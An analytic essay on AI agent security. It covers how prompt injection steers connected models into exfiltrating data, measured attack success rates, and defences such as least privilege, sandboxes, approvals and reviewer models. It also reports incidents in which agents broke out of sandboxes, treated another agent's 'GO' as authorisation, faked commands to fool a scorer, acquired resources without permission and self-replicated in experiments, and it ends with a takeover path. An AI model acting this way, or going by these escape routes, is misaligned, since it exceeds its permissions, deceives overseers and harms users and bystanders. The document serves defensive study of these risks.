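Each is ordinary and useful. Together, they let an attacker's instruction reach the model and make it read private data and send that data out. Removing any one of them stops this kind of theft, but not other kinds of harm. Priya's joke didn't use private data or send anything out, and an injected instruction to delete files wouldn't have to either.

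A model that can read web pages can also send data out, which is easy to overlook. To fetch a page, a program sends the server an address, and an address can contain almost any text. A request for a picture, such as `GET /picture?note=cake-on-friday`, also delivers the note to whoever runs the server, who can read it in the server's records. If an injected instruction makes the model replace the note with a password, that person gets the password, even if the server has no picture. OpenAI's 2023 browser, which was limited to GET requests, still allowed this.

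If the model includes an image in its answer and the chat software loads images automatically, the software sends the image's address, so the model doesn't have to make the request itself. The model can also offer the user a link to click.

Willison gives an example of one tool with all three abilities, a server that connected models to GitHub, where programmers store code. The server could read private code, read public bug reports, which anyone can file, and propose changes to public projects, which anyone could see. An attacker could therefore file a bug report containing an instruction to copy private information into a proposed change.

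A similar attack worked on Antigravity, Google's commercial programming tool, in a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor. According to Willison (2025), in *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, PromptArmor put instructions in type one pixel high on a web page that looked like a guide for programmers. Google's model Gemini read the page while helping a user. It then collected credentials and code from the user's workspace and sent them out by having a browser visit a site that the attacker controlled.

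Researchers have found such holes in many other products, including ChatGPT, Slack and xAI's Grok. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, which could leak data without the user doing anything. Willison notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases he collected, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. But they can't do this for users who combine tools from different providers, because no single vendor controls the combination.

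### The goal can belong to a stranger

The four-step argument began with a model that selects actions to complete the task somebody gave it. In prompt injection, an attacker sets the task, and the model works out how to complete it using the access the user provided. This can harm Tom even if the model has no wish to harm him and no aim that lasts beyond the conversation, because models tend to follow instructions in the text they read.

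This partly supports Searle's view that computers are dangerous only when people misuse them, since a person does intend the harm. But that person has no account on the system, and the user has done nothing wrong, so vetting users or teaching them to behave responsibly would not help.

Text from outside can also redirect a model without a human attacker. During the Hugging Face intrusion, some of OpenAI's agents joined the attack partly because another agent had given them an assignment. This isn't quite prompt injection, because those agents were looking for help.

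### What repetition does to a small risk

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a test in which an attacker who adapted and combined known techniques succeeded 1% of the time, and calls this a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. The reason is that attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

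1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 0.01, 100 attempts give a 63% chance, and 500 give more than 99%.

But real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model from a test by the security company Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula predicts a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99% in 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

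The likely explanation is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, a model might fail every time in 5% of situations and never in the rest. An attacker would then succeed in 5% of situations, whether they made one attempt or a hundred in each. The average success rate doesn't show how much situations differ, so a developer can't work out the risk from persistent attackers by measuring single attempts and has to test repeated ones.

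Attackers can also send one email to many people. If the email has a 0.2% chance of working on each person's assistant, sending it to 10,000 people will succeed 20 times on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. Each person would see at most one suspicious email.

### Measured success rates in 2026

Rates from different tests are hard to compare because the tests use different attacks, tasks and numbers of attempts. The table gives the number of attempts allowed and any defences added to the model, where the sources report them.

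| Model and date | Test | Added defences | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Restricted coding tasks | None | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a graphical interface | None | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a graphical interface | None | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a graphical interface | Anthropic's safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
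| Claude Opus 5, July | Gray Swan benchmark | None reported | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Gray Swan benchmark | None reported | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Gray Swan benchmark | None reported | 15 | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Using a web browser | None | Not reported | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Using a web browser | Input checks and action review | Not reported | 0 of 129 scenarios |
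| GPT-6 Sol, October | OpenAI's own test | Not reported | Not reported | 2.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | Gray Swan tracker | None reported | 15 | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, December | Gray Swan tracker | None reported | 15 | 94.3% |

VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's report on the model. The results depended heavily on the setting. The model resisted every attack in restricted coding tasks but failed most of the time when it operated a graphical interface under repeated attack, even with safeguards.

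Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes July benchmark results showing that Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from a company other than Anthropic, failed 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that the benchmark used 1,130 different attacks in 28 scenarios. It also explains that the browser defences check the text the model reads for injected instructions and use a separate classifier to review risky actions before they happen.

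No successes in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but it doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be consistent with a rate of about 2%. Real attackers would also study the defences and look for attacks that Anthropic hadn't tried.

The December figures come from Gray Swan's new public tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Nvidia's Nemotron, which anyone can download and run, failed about 40 times as often as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a failure rate of 64.7% for another downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A business that chooses such a model to save money or keep its data in-house takes on much more of this risk unless it adds its own defences.

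Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* refers to version 2.0 of its prompt injection benchmark, so the difference between 2.0% in July and 2.3% in December may not be meaningful.

Public competitions can produce attacks that a developer might not think of. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Participants had to hijack an agent without its user noticing, and they succeeded against every model. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote up the results with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies.

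### Whether the problem can be solved

Developers have three main ways to make a model harder to redirect. They can train it to resist injected instructions, mark outside text so the model can recognise it, or use separate software to detect attacks.

Training a model to resist attacks works better when the attacks are varied. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study that used two automated tools to attack a small open model, Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each set, then tested both copies with new attacks on 40 difficult tasks. At worst, the copy trained on the larger set failed on 19 tasks and the other on 11. The researchers think the first tool had mostly reworded a few tricks, so the model learned to resist those and little else. Forty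 tasks is a small test, but three of their four experiments showed the same pattern.

They then rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques and trained the model to check before each action whether it served the user's request. Ready-made attacks on the retrained models succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers that revised their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

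Detection software can block an attack but also stop the user's work. In the same study, a detector called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks of one kind than the retrained model did. But it discarded every document it flagged, including information the agent needed, and the agent completed only 16% of its users' tasks. In Tom's case, such a detector would remove both the joke and the news that his meeting had moved.

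David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection the way programmers solved SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted assistant that outsiders may always be able to trick into using its access for them. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic still describes prompt injection as an active security problem, despite the article's more optimistic title.

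The measured improvements are compatible with this pessimism, because David C's argument is about guarantees, and a model without one may still fail very rarely. The acceptable failure rate depends on what the model can do and how many people will attack it. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security that is a failing grade. A failure rate of one in twenty might be acceptable for an assistant that can only add calendar entries, but not for one that can make payments.

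Prompt injection has caused few incidents so far. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, still ranks it as the most dangerous threat to applications built on language models. The number of incidents may be low because few agents have yet had access worth exploiting, or because victims don't notice attacks.

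David C fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. Programmers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, by which time most websites used databases and few of the sites' owners had protected them. He advises developers to assume that some prompt injections will succeed and to limit the damage. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

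## Limiting what a connected model can reach

Limiting a model's access reduces the damage it can do, whether an injected instruction redirects it or it takes a harmful shortcut on its own. One early proposal gave the system no connections at all, which is much stricter than anything in today's products.

### Confining a system to answering questions

An *Oracle AI* is a system that does nothing in the world except answer questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* page credits Bostrom with the name. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the idea as a way to use a superintelligent system whose goals might be flawed. It covers how to secure the machine physically, which questions would be safe to ask, and whether the system might persuade people to release it, and concludes that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

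If a city asks an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, how to reduce traffic, the oracle can propose closing a road. A person has to close it and can refuse, so the protection depends on that person's judgement. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even a perfectly isolated oracle affects the world through its answers, which could include manipulation, bribery or blackmail. In informal experiments, one person played the oracle and tried to persuade another to release it, and the oracle players succeeded surprisingly often. These games show that containment can fail through the supervisor, though they don't measure how persuasive any model is.

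The philosopher David Chalmers thought that a leakproof system was "impossible, or at least pointless", according to *On Controllability of AI* (2020). It would be pointless because nobody could use a system that lets nothing out.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that strict containment is impossible in principle because it requires deciding beforehand whether running a program will harm people. A program could run a second program and do something harmful once the second one finishes. Predicting the harm would then require knowing whether the second program ever finishes, and no procedure can determine that for every program.

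As *On Controllability of AI* notes, the proof covers only arbitrary programs. An engineer doesn't have to judge every possible program, because she can refuse to run the ones she can't assess, or run them on a machine with no network connection. The theorem rules out a perfect detector of harm, but it doesn't show that containment always fails.

Writers on AI confinement mostly asked whether it would work, and said less about whether people would keep using it. An oracle, a model that only answers questions, can tell a user that a meeting has moved, but the user still has to change the calendar. People use agents to avoid that work. A company that offers only an oracle may also lose customers to one whose model can book a restaurant table. The Center for AI Safety suspected that this kind of competitive pressure was behind Anthropic's link to Zapier in 2023. By August 2026, according to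 TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), companies were connecting agents to customer databases, code repositories and financial software.

Only partial restrictions remain. Under the earlier condition for a single task, a system breaks the rules when *p*₁ − *p*₀ exceeds *c*. Training can raise *c*, the weight on the rules. Restrictions lower *p*₁, the chance that an action outside the rules succeeds, whether or not the training worked.

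### Permissions and credentials

Under least privilege, the agent on the cluster would have an account without permission to cancel other people's jobs, so it couldn't do so even if it were mistaken, hijacked or taking a shortcut.

The rule assumes that somebody can say in advance what the task needs and will keep the answer up to date. Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe how this goes wrong in their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). In one scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts for convenience, and reviews the permissions only on the first day. An attacker who later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can then use the agent's access to approve payments, and the logs record this as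 normal activity by a trusted agent.

In another scenario, an agent is allowed to write to any file on the company's devices so that it can install security patches. An employee with no special rights asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

Tight permissions slow the user down, since the agent has to stop and ask whenever it lacks one. They can also backfire if an administrator removes one the task requires, because *p*₀ then falls and the agent has more to gain from looking for another way.

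Short-lived credentials expire when a job ends or after a set time, which limits how long a thief can use a leaked or stolen key. A one-hour key is useful to a thief for at most an hour, rather than up to a year for a one-year key. But a thief can still act before the key expires, and expiry does little if a flaw in the service issuing the keys lets an intruder get new ones. OpenAI reports that in June 2026 its agents used a flaw in the package service's system for renewing credentials to make themselves administrators.

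Short-lived credentials need software to issue them, and a long task may fail when its credential expires partway through. Many organisations haven't adopted them. In a survey that O'Reilly cites, 91% of respondents said that at least half of their privileged access was always on.

### Network limits and sandboxes

A network can allow everything except known bad destinations, or it can block everything except a short approved list, an approach engineers call *default-deny*. For outgoing traffic, default-deny keeps an agent from contacting unapproved systems and makes it harder for an injected instruction to send data to an attacker. This protection depends on approved destinations not forwarding requests elsewhere. Default-deny also makes agents worse at open-ended work, because nobody can list in advance every site a research task will need.

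A sandbox contains the effects of code, not the messages it produces. It can fail because of a flaw in the isolation or because someone left an opening. TechTarget reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, found an unintended internet connection during a test and used it to look up answers on GitHub. Isolation also makes a model less useful. The 2023 code interpreter couldn't fetch a web page, and an agent can't book a table without changing something outside the sandbox.

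### Asking a person

ASD's ACSC recommends that a person approve any action that is hard to reverse or could do a lot of damage, such as deleting important records, before the agent takes it. It also recommends that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

Approval stops a harmful request only if the person reads it, understands it and refuses. People who see a long run of harmless requests tend to stop reading them, which security engineers call *approval fatigue*, so asking for more approvals can reduce protection. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and its user properly reads one in ten. If the user recognises every harmful request they read, they stop 10% of the harmful ones. Now suppose the software asks only about the riskiest 20 requests, which include 80% of the harmful ones, and the user reads nine in ten. The user then stops 0.8 × 0.9 =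 72%. These figures are invented, and real ones will vary between workplaces. A company can estimate its own by mixing in harmless test requests that a careful person would refuse and counting how many are approved.

Even an attentive person may not see what a step is for. A request to install a package looks the same whether or not the package is safe, and harm may come from a sequence of steps that each look reasonable.

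An approval also has to come from someone entitled to give it. OpenAI describes an agent in the July intrusion that hesitated before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. To prevent this, a confirmation step in the software would have had to use a channel that agents couldn't write to.

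Requiring approval makes the user wait. An agent that needs approval at three in the morning might not finish the report until nine, and a user who minds the delay will look for the setting that turns the requests off.

### Asking a second model

A second model can review actions at any hour, without the boredom a human reviewer might feel. In OpenAI's programming agent Codex, a mode called auto-review has another model check tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. The software then blocks a risky call or asks the user about it.

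Long attacks give a reviewer many chances. If it catches each dangerous step with probability *r*, and its errors are independent, an attack of *k* dangerous steps gets through unnoticed with probability

(1 − *r*)ᵏ.

If *r* is 0.8 and there are five steps, the chance that the reviewer accepts all five is about 1 in 3,000. But the errors may not be independent. A reviewer that accepts a bad argument at the first step, as monitors would have accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated, will probably accept it at the other four, which makes the chance closer to 1 in 5. Giving the reviewer only the action and the permissions, without the agent's explanation, might reduce this problem, but the reviewer would know less about what the action was for.

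Review also uses computing time and produces false alarms. If an agent makes 10,000 calls a day and the reviewer wrongly stops 1% of them, somebody has to deal with 100 interruptions a day, which brings back approval fatigue.

### Actions that can be undone

Some harmful actions will happen, and backups, drafts and delayed deletion reduce the damage they do. Jason Lemkin got his database back after Replit's agent deleted it, so he lost some time but kept his business records. ASD's ACSC advises organisations to prioritise reversibility over efficiency, to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, and to run agents where they can't write to the logs.

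Backups protect against damage only if the agent can't reach them too and someone notices the damage before they expire. They don't help with harms that can't be undone, such as a stranger reading a private file. Delaying actions so that users can cancel them also annoys people, since a payment that the user can cancel for an hour arrives an hour late.

### The Rule of Two

In 2025 Meta published a rule for combining abilities, which it called the *Agents Rule of Two*. Without supervision, an agent should have at most two of these three in a session:

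- it processes input that an outsider could have written;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise it.

Meta's rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it counts changing things as well as sending data out. Priya's joke sent nothing out, so it falls outside the trifecta. However, it is a warning sign under Meta's rule, because Tom's assistant reads other people's email, has access to his private inbox and can edit his calendar.

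The rule depends on telling trusted input from untrusted input, which is hard when hundreds of employees can edit the same internal page. A user can also break it without any warning by adding a third tool to two that were acceptable together. Because the rule is aimed at instructions from outsiders, it gives little protection when no outsider is involved. The agent that cancelled a colleague's job read only the company's own queue and had just two of the three properties, so it complied with the rule. The rule also excludes one of the things people most want, an assistant that reads email and acts on it unattended.

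### OpenAI's package service

OpenAI had several of these restrictions in place in July 2026, but its isolated test agents could still reach the internet indirectly through Artifactory, the package service. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time. Some work needed packages, and it was safer for agents to fetch them from an internal service than to contact public sites.

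Computer scientists have a rule, as stated in *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), that if a confined program calls an unreliable program, the called program must be confined too. Artifactory turned out to be unreliable because it had several previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI hadn't confined it.

| Restriction | In OpenAI's tests | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Agents shared one login to the package service | They could write to the service, and left each other notes |
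| Short-lived credentials | Hugging Face users had exposed keys that still worked | Agents used the keys to get in |
| Default-deny network | Agents had no direct route to the internet | They sent requests through the package service |
| Sandbox | Each agent's code ran in isolation | Two agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox |
| Human judgement | Staff investigated an alert in June | They let the test continue |
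| Second model | No reviewing model or reasoning monitor ran on these tests | Nothing flagged the agents' plans |
| Reversible actions | OpenAI could rebuild its own service | Nobody could recall the private data that agents had copied |

The network controls stopped the second of those agents when it tried to reach the internet directly after taking over its virtual machine. It got out only through the package service. OpenAI rebuilt that service in early July, removed the shared login from new work and limited the kinds of request that agents could make. But it left the route in place, and the agents soon found another flaw. After the intrusion, OpenAI removed Artifactory from that research environment completely.

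A second route was deliberately provided, as some training runs had access to a controlled web service. In May, agents used it both to read pages and to send changes to Hugging Face using exposed keys. OpenAI's controls on the service had not enforced the 2023 distinction between reading and writing.

### OpenAI's 100-fold figure

OpenAI found in a preliminary test that its products' software and instructions could reduce attacks on outside infrastructure more than 100-fold. It built the test after the incident and covered only its own models. OpenAI credits ChatGPT's settings in its blog post and in one part of its technical report, but credits Codex's settings in another part, so it isn't clear whether there was one experiment or two.

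If the figure holds up, it is remarkable, because the model wasn't retrained. But the software and the instructions changed together, so the figure doesn't show which of them mattered. Codex's instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds, whereas the comparison used the short, generic instructions that OpenAI gives research models. The phrase "can drop" also describes a good case rather than an average. And instructions are a soft limit, since they work by influencing what the model selects, and a prompt injection can influence it in the opposite direction.

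OpenAI also ran auto-review on records of the July runs. In these preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested or how many harmless actions the reviewer would have stopped. The records also can't show how an agent would respond to being blocked. A persistent agent may try another route, which the reviewer would also have to judge.

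The monitors that read a model's reasoning did well on the same kind of test. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is also OpenAI's own estimate, made after its investigators knew what to look for.

### What developers and CERT-In recommend

OpenAI announced its changes in August. High-risk code has to run inside virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network control that neither the code nor a compromised service should be able to alter. OpenAI is also adding tripwires and regularly using its own models to attack its research environment. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the run.

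The September 20 incident was an early test of these arrangements. The monitor worked quickly, but the kill switch failed.

Some of OpenAI's changes concern training. The company is expanding the rewards for models that recognise a broken task and stop, and building exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. These changes should raise *c*, and they address the reason the agents looked for a way out.

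Hugging Face replaced every credential its infrastructure used, even on clusters the agents had never reached, according to the security company Token Security. It also stopped using a single administrator credential across several clusters. Its systems now flag keys used from an unexpected place, which makes a stolen key less useful before it expires. AISI is building finer network controls into its tests and now requires a justification for internet access.

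CERT-In's advisory of October 15 has advice for both sides. NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* lists what it asks of developers:

- isolate tests, with outgoing traffic denied by default;
- use synthetic credentials in place of real ones;
- monitor agents in real time;
- promptly tell CERT-In and the organisation concerned if an agent touches a real system.

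Yeni Şafak's *India’s cybersecurity agency says AI agents breached its computer systems* adds that all testing should take place in simulated environments.

Organisations should search their code for exposed credentials, including old versions they have since corrected. ETV Bharat reports that CERT-In also wants them to replace any credential they find, switch off forgotten test services, and keep logs for at least 180 days. After a confirmed break-in, they should treat their systems as compromised until investigators have cleared them. Organisations that run agents themselves should give each run its own short-lived identity, access only to the destinations it needs, and a log that is hard to tamper with.

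Indian organisations must already report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them. None of the organisations in the disclosed cases had noticed the incidents themselves, so their six hours began only when a developer contacted them. Until detection improves, the reporting system depends on developers searching their records and admitting what they find.

### Ordinary computer security?

Almost everything on these lists is familiar to security engineers, and some conclude that agents are an ordinary security problem. ASD's ACSC advises organisations to handle agents within their existing security programmes because AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems". CERT-In reports in *Advisories* that the root weaknesses were conventional in every recent agent incident it observed.

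The opposing view is that ordinary security relies on assumptions about attackers that don't hold for capable agents. A company may leave a small weakness unfixed because a person would need weeks to find it, or because an attacker could only use it together with three others. OpenAI warns that agents can share discoveries and combine weaknesses that look minor when engineers assess them separately. CERT-In found that agents exploit old gaps faster and more thoroughly than human attackers.

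An agent that can't finish its task may search the company's controls for a gap, using a login the company gave it. Companies normally design their defences against outsiders and expect the programs they install to do their jobs. ASD's ACSC accepts that rules designed for human staff don't always carry over to agents.

The incidents support the first view about causes and the second about how little room for error there is. Shared logins, exposed keys and misconfigured networks appear in nearly every case, and engineers have known how to fix them for decades. Fixing them would have prevented most of the break-ins in Anthropic's tests and in India. It might not have been enough at OpenAI, because the agents also found unknown flaws and needed only one route that engineers had overlooked. Independent layers of security are therefore more important than before, since a second control helps only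 if the flaw that defeats the first doesn't defeat it too.

Most restrictions also depend on people keeping them in place when they are inconvenient. The five governments' agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and never giving them broad access. A customer who followed that advice strictly would have to turn off most of what leading companies' agents now offer.

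## How far the harm could spread

The incidents of 2026 support the conclusion of the four-step argument, that a connected model can harm other people while completing its task. Whether such a model could cause a catastrophe is a separate question. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful scale from an earlier paper by Stix and colleagues. A "deviation" does little damage and is easy to stop. A "bounded" loss of control is severe, but people can still stop it. A "strict" loss of control is severe and hard to stop. The Hugging Face intrusion exposed a limited amount of data and ended within days, so it belongs near the bottom of this scale.

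To cause harm at the top of the scale, an AI system would probably have to gain resources, persist beyond one task, copy itself, access critical systems and withstand attempts to correct it. The evidence is stronger for some of these abilities than for others.

### Gaining resources and lasting beyond one task

Agents normally run on computing power that a person provides, which limits how long they can continue. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) points out that an agent able to earn money and spend it on computing power would no longer depend on any single user.

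There are early signs of agents acquiring resources without permission. PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026), relaying an Axios report, describes how an agent built by an Alibaba-affiliated team started mining cryptocurrency during training without being told to, which set off security alarms. But agents have had less consistent success on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5, for example, could break into a company's database but couldn't pay for a phone number.

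The July agents' work outlasted individual runs because they left notes, tools and credentials where later agents could find them. Training can also carry behavior forward by building a habit into the model, so that agents don't need to remember earlier runs. OpenAI found that some agents learned to use improvised message channels during training and that training reinforced the habit. It thinks this probably made the message board a more obvious idea when the model was later tested.

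### Copying itself

UK AISI tests models on RepliBench, a set of tasks that each cover one skill needed for self-replication, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

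The tests used simplified tasks in controlled settings. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping their access. UK AISI judged the models unlikely to succeed in the real world and saw none try to replicate spontaneously.

RepliBench tests replication skills separately, so UK AISI treats failure as more informative than success. A model that lacks the individual skills probably can't replicate, but one that has them all may still fail to combine them. If replication took four stages and a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴).

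A newer experiment tested the whole sequence. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told agents to do the following:

1. Find and exploit a flaw in a website running on another machine.
2. Extract a login for that machine.
3. Copy over a model's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the software that runs it as an agent.
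4. Start the copy and check that it responds.

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. GPT-5.4's rate on the same basis was 33%, but it refused more than half the time, so its rate over all runs was about 15%. None of these models could reach its own weights, which are on its developer's servers, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5, which anyone can download.

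Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller downloadable model, copied itself in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. In one demonstration, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy passed the original prompt to the next, and nobody intervened.

The targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw, no defensive software, a login stored where the agent could find it, and a graphics processor powerful enough to run the model. The prompt also named the machine to attack.

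These conditions matter because a population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody shuts it down. If a copy makes *m* attempts and each succeeds with probability *s*, growth requires

*ms* > 1.

At the 33% rate, a copy needs four attempts to produce more than one new copy on average. At 6%, the rate for the larger Qwen model on its third machine, it needs 17. Air and colleagues report that a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. That would allow at least 240 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.5% would be enough with an unlimited supply of suitable targets. The supply is limited because few machines on the internet have the necessary processors, and fewer still are also easy to break into. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle,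 but they didn't test this.

A leading model would also need to steal its own weights and find much more hardware to run on, all without instructions. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to take its weights in 35–80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%.

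A technologist quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* called the study's result "more a worm with a planner attached, not consciousness scaling". That seems right, but a worm that can plan could look for a different flaw on each machine, as Qwen3.6-27B did.

### Reaching critical systems and withstanding correction

OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" level for hacking ability. As Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* explains, a model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The July agents showed part of this ability when they exploited unknown flaws and got into a company's production systems. In September, OpenAI placed its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at the Critical level, as it announced in *Path to Astra*.

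None of the incidents described in earlier sections disrupted a power grid, a hospital or a payment network. But an agent may not need to break into such systems, because people are giving agents access. UK AISI found autonomous systems already operating in finance, where some transfer cryptocurrency and other assets.

So far, attempts at correction have mostly succeeded. OpenAI's staff reported shutting down all work on the research model's family by July 23, three days after they linked it to the attack. They then found another, little-used version and shut it down on July 29. Nothing suggests that the model resisted. Still, OpenAI took six more days to find every version inside the company, and copies on outside machines would be much harder to find.

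Platformer quotes a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that an agent at OpenAI left instructions on how agents could escape the company's internal constraints. One source said monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters couldn't establish whether any of this was linked to the July agents.

OpenAI and METR's investigators also give different impressions of how far the July agents interfered with records of their own actions. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors saw, and that there was little evidence that the agents tried to fool human reviewers. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. She agrees that the agents were targeting the automated scorer. However, the faked commands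 could also mislead a person reading the transcripts.

### How strong the evidence is overall

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and reward hacking. Three members of the team independently judged whether each study measured the right thing, whether it covered enough of it, and whether its results would apply outside the laboratory. The team concluded that loss of control was "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they used pointed in opposite directions.

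No study scored highly on whether its results would apply in real use. This may be hard to fix, since a fully realistic test of whether an AI system can escape and spread would itself be dangerous. The review also covers models only up to mid-2025, before the Palisade Research experiment by Air and colleagues and the July intrusion. The intrusion is much stronger evidence about real systems than most laboratory tests, but only for the behavior it involved, which was agents hacking and trying to deceive a scorer on live systems, and it doesn't show a model copying itself.

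In February 2026 more than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published the second International AI Safety Report (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the report found that AI systems had become better at operating autonomously and that a risk of losing control remained. The first edition had distinguished active loss of control, in which systems evade or oppose oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions until they can no longer oversee them effectively. Uuk and colleagues left passive loss of control out of their review, so their verdict does not cover it.

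### Three routes to wider harm

A single system could escalate by using each gain to make the next. For example, it could steal a credential, use it to obtain computing power, and run more copies of itself. This route requires nearly all of the five abilities, and the evidence for it is the weakest.

Many agents could also act together, so that no single agent needs every ability. One can find credentials while another works out how to use them. The July intrusion worked this way, but it mostly ended when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, which showed a weakness of this approach. A group that depends on its host's computers is still easy to switch off once someone discovers it.

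Small harms could add up without any agent escalating or cooperating. Suppose, for illustration, that agents carry out 50 million tasks a day and that 1 in 100,000 costs a bystander $400. That makes 500 losses a day and $73 million a year, which is serious but spread thinly enough for insurance and refunds to handle. If a faulty update raises the rate to 1 in 100 for a single day, there are 500,000 losses that day, worth $200 million, and they all reach the same banks and help desks at once. The danger arises because many customers rely on the same model, so their agents fail in the same way at the same time. Even if no agent resists correction, people may be slow to switch off something they have come to depend on.

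### Four readings of the July intrusion

Cotra, speaking for herself and not for METR, wrote in late August that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In most of the earlier cases, a single agent edited a test or opened an answer file, while in this one more than a thousand agents worked together for days to defeat a scorer.

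She thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to set up a *rogue deployment*, meaning a hidden group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company without its knowledge. She expects agents to be capable of this within about six months, or roughly by the end of February 2027. From there, she describes a possible path to takeover:

1. The hidden agents weaken the systems meant to detect them.
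2. They bring newer, more capable models into the group.
3. The company hands more of its work to those models, until the group controls the company's AI development.
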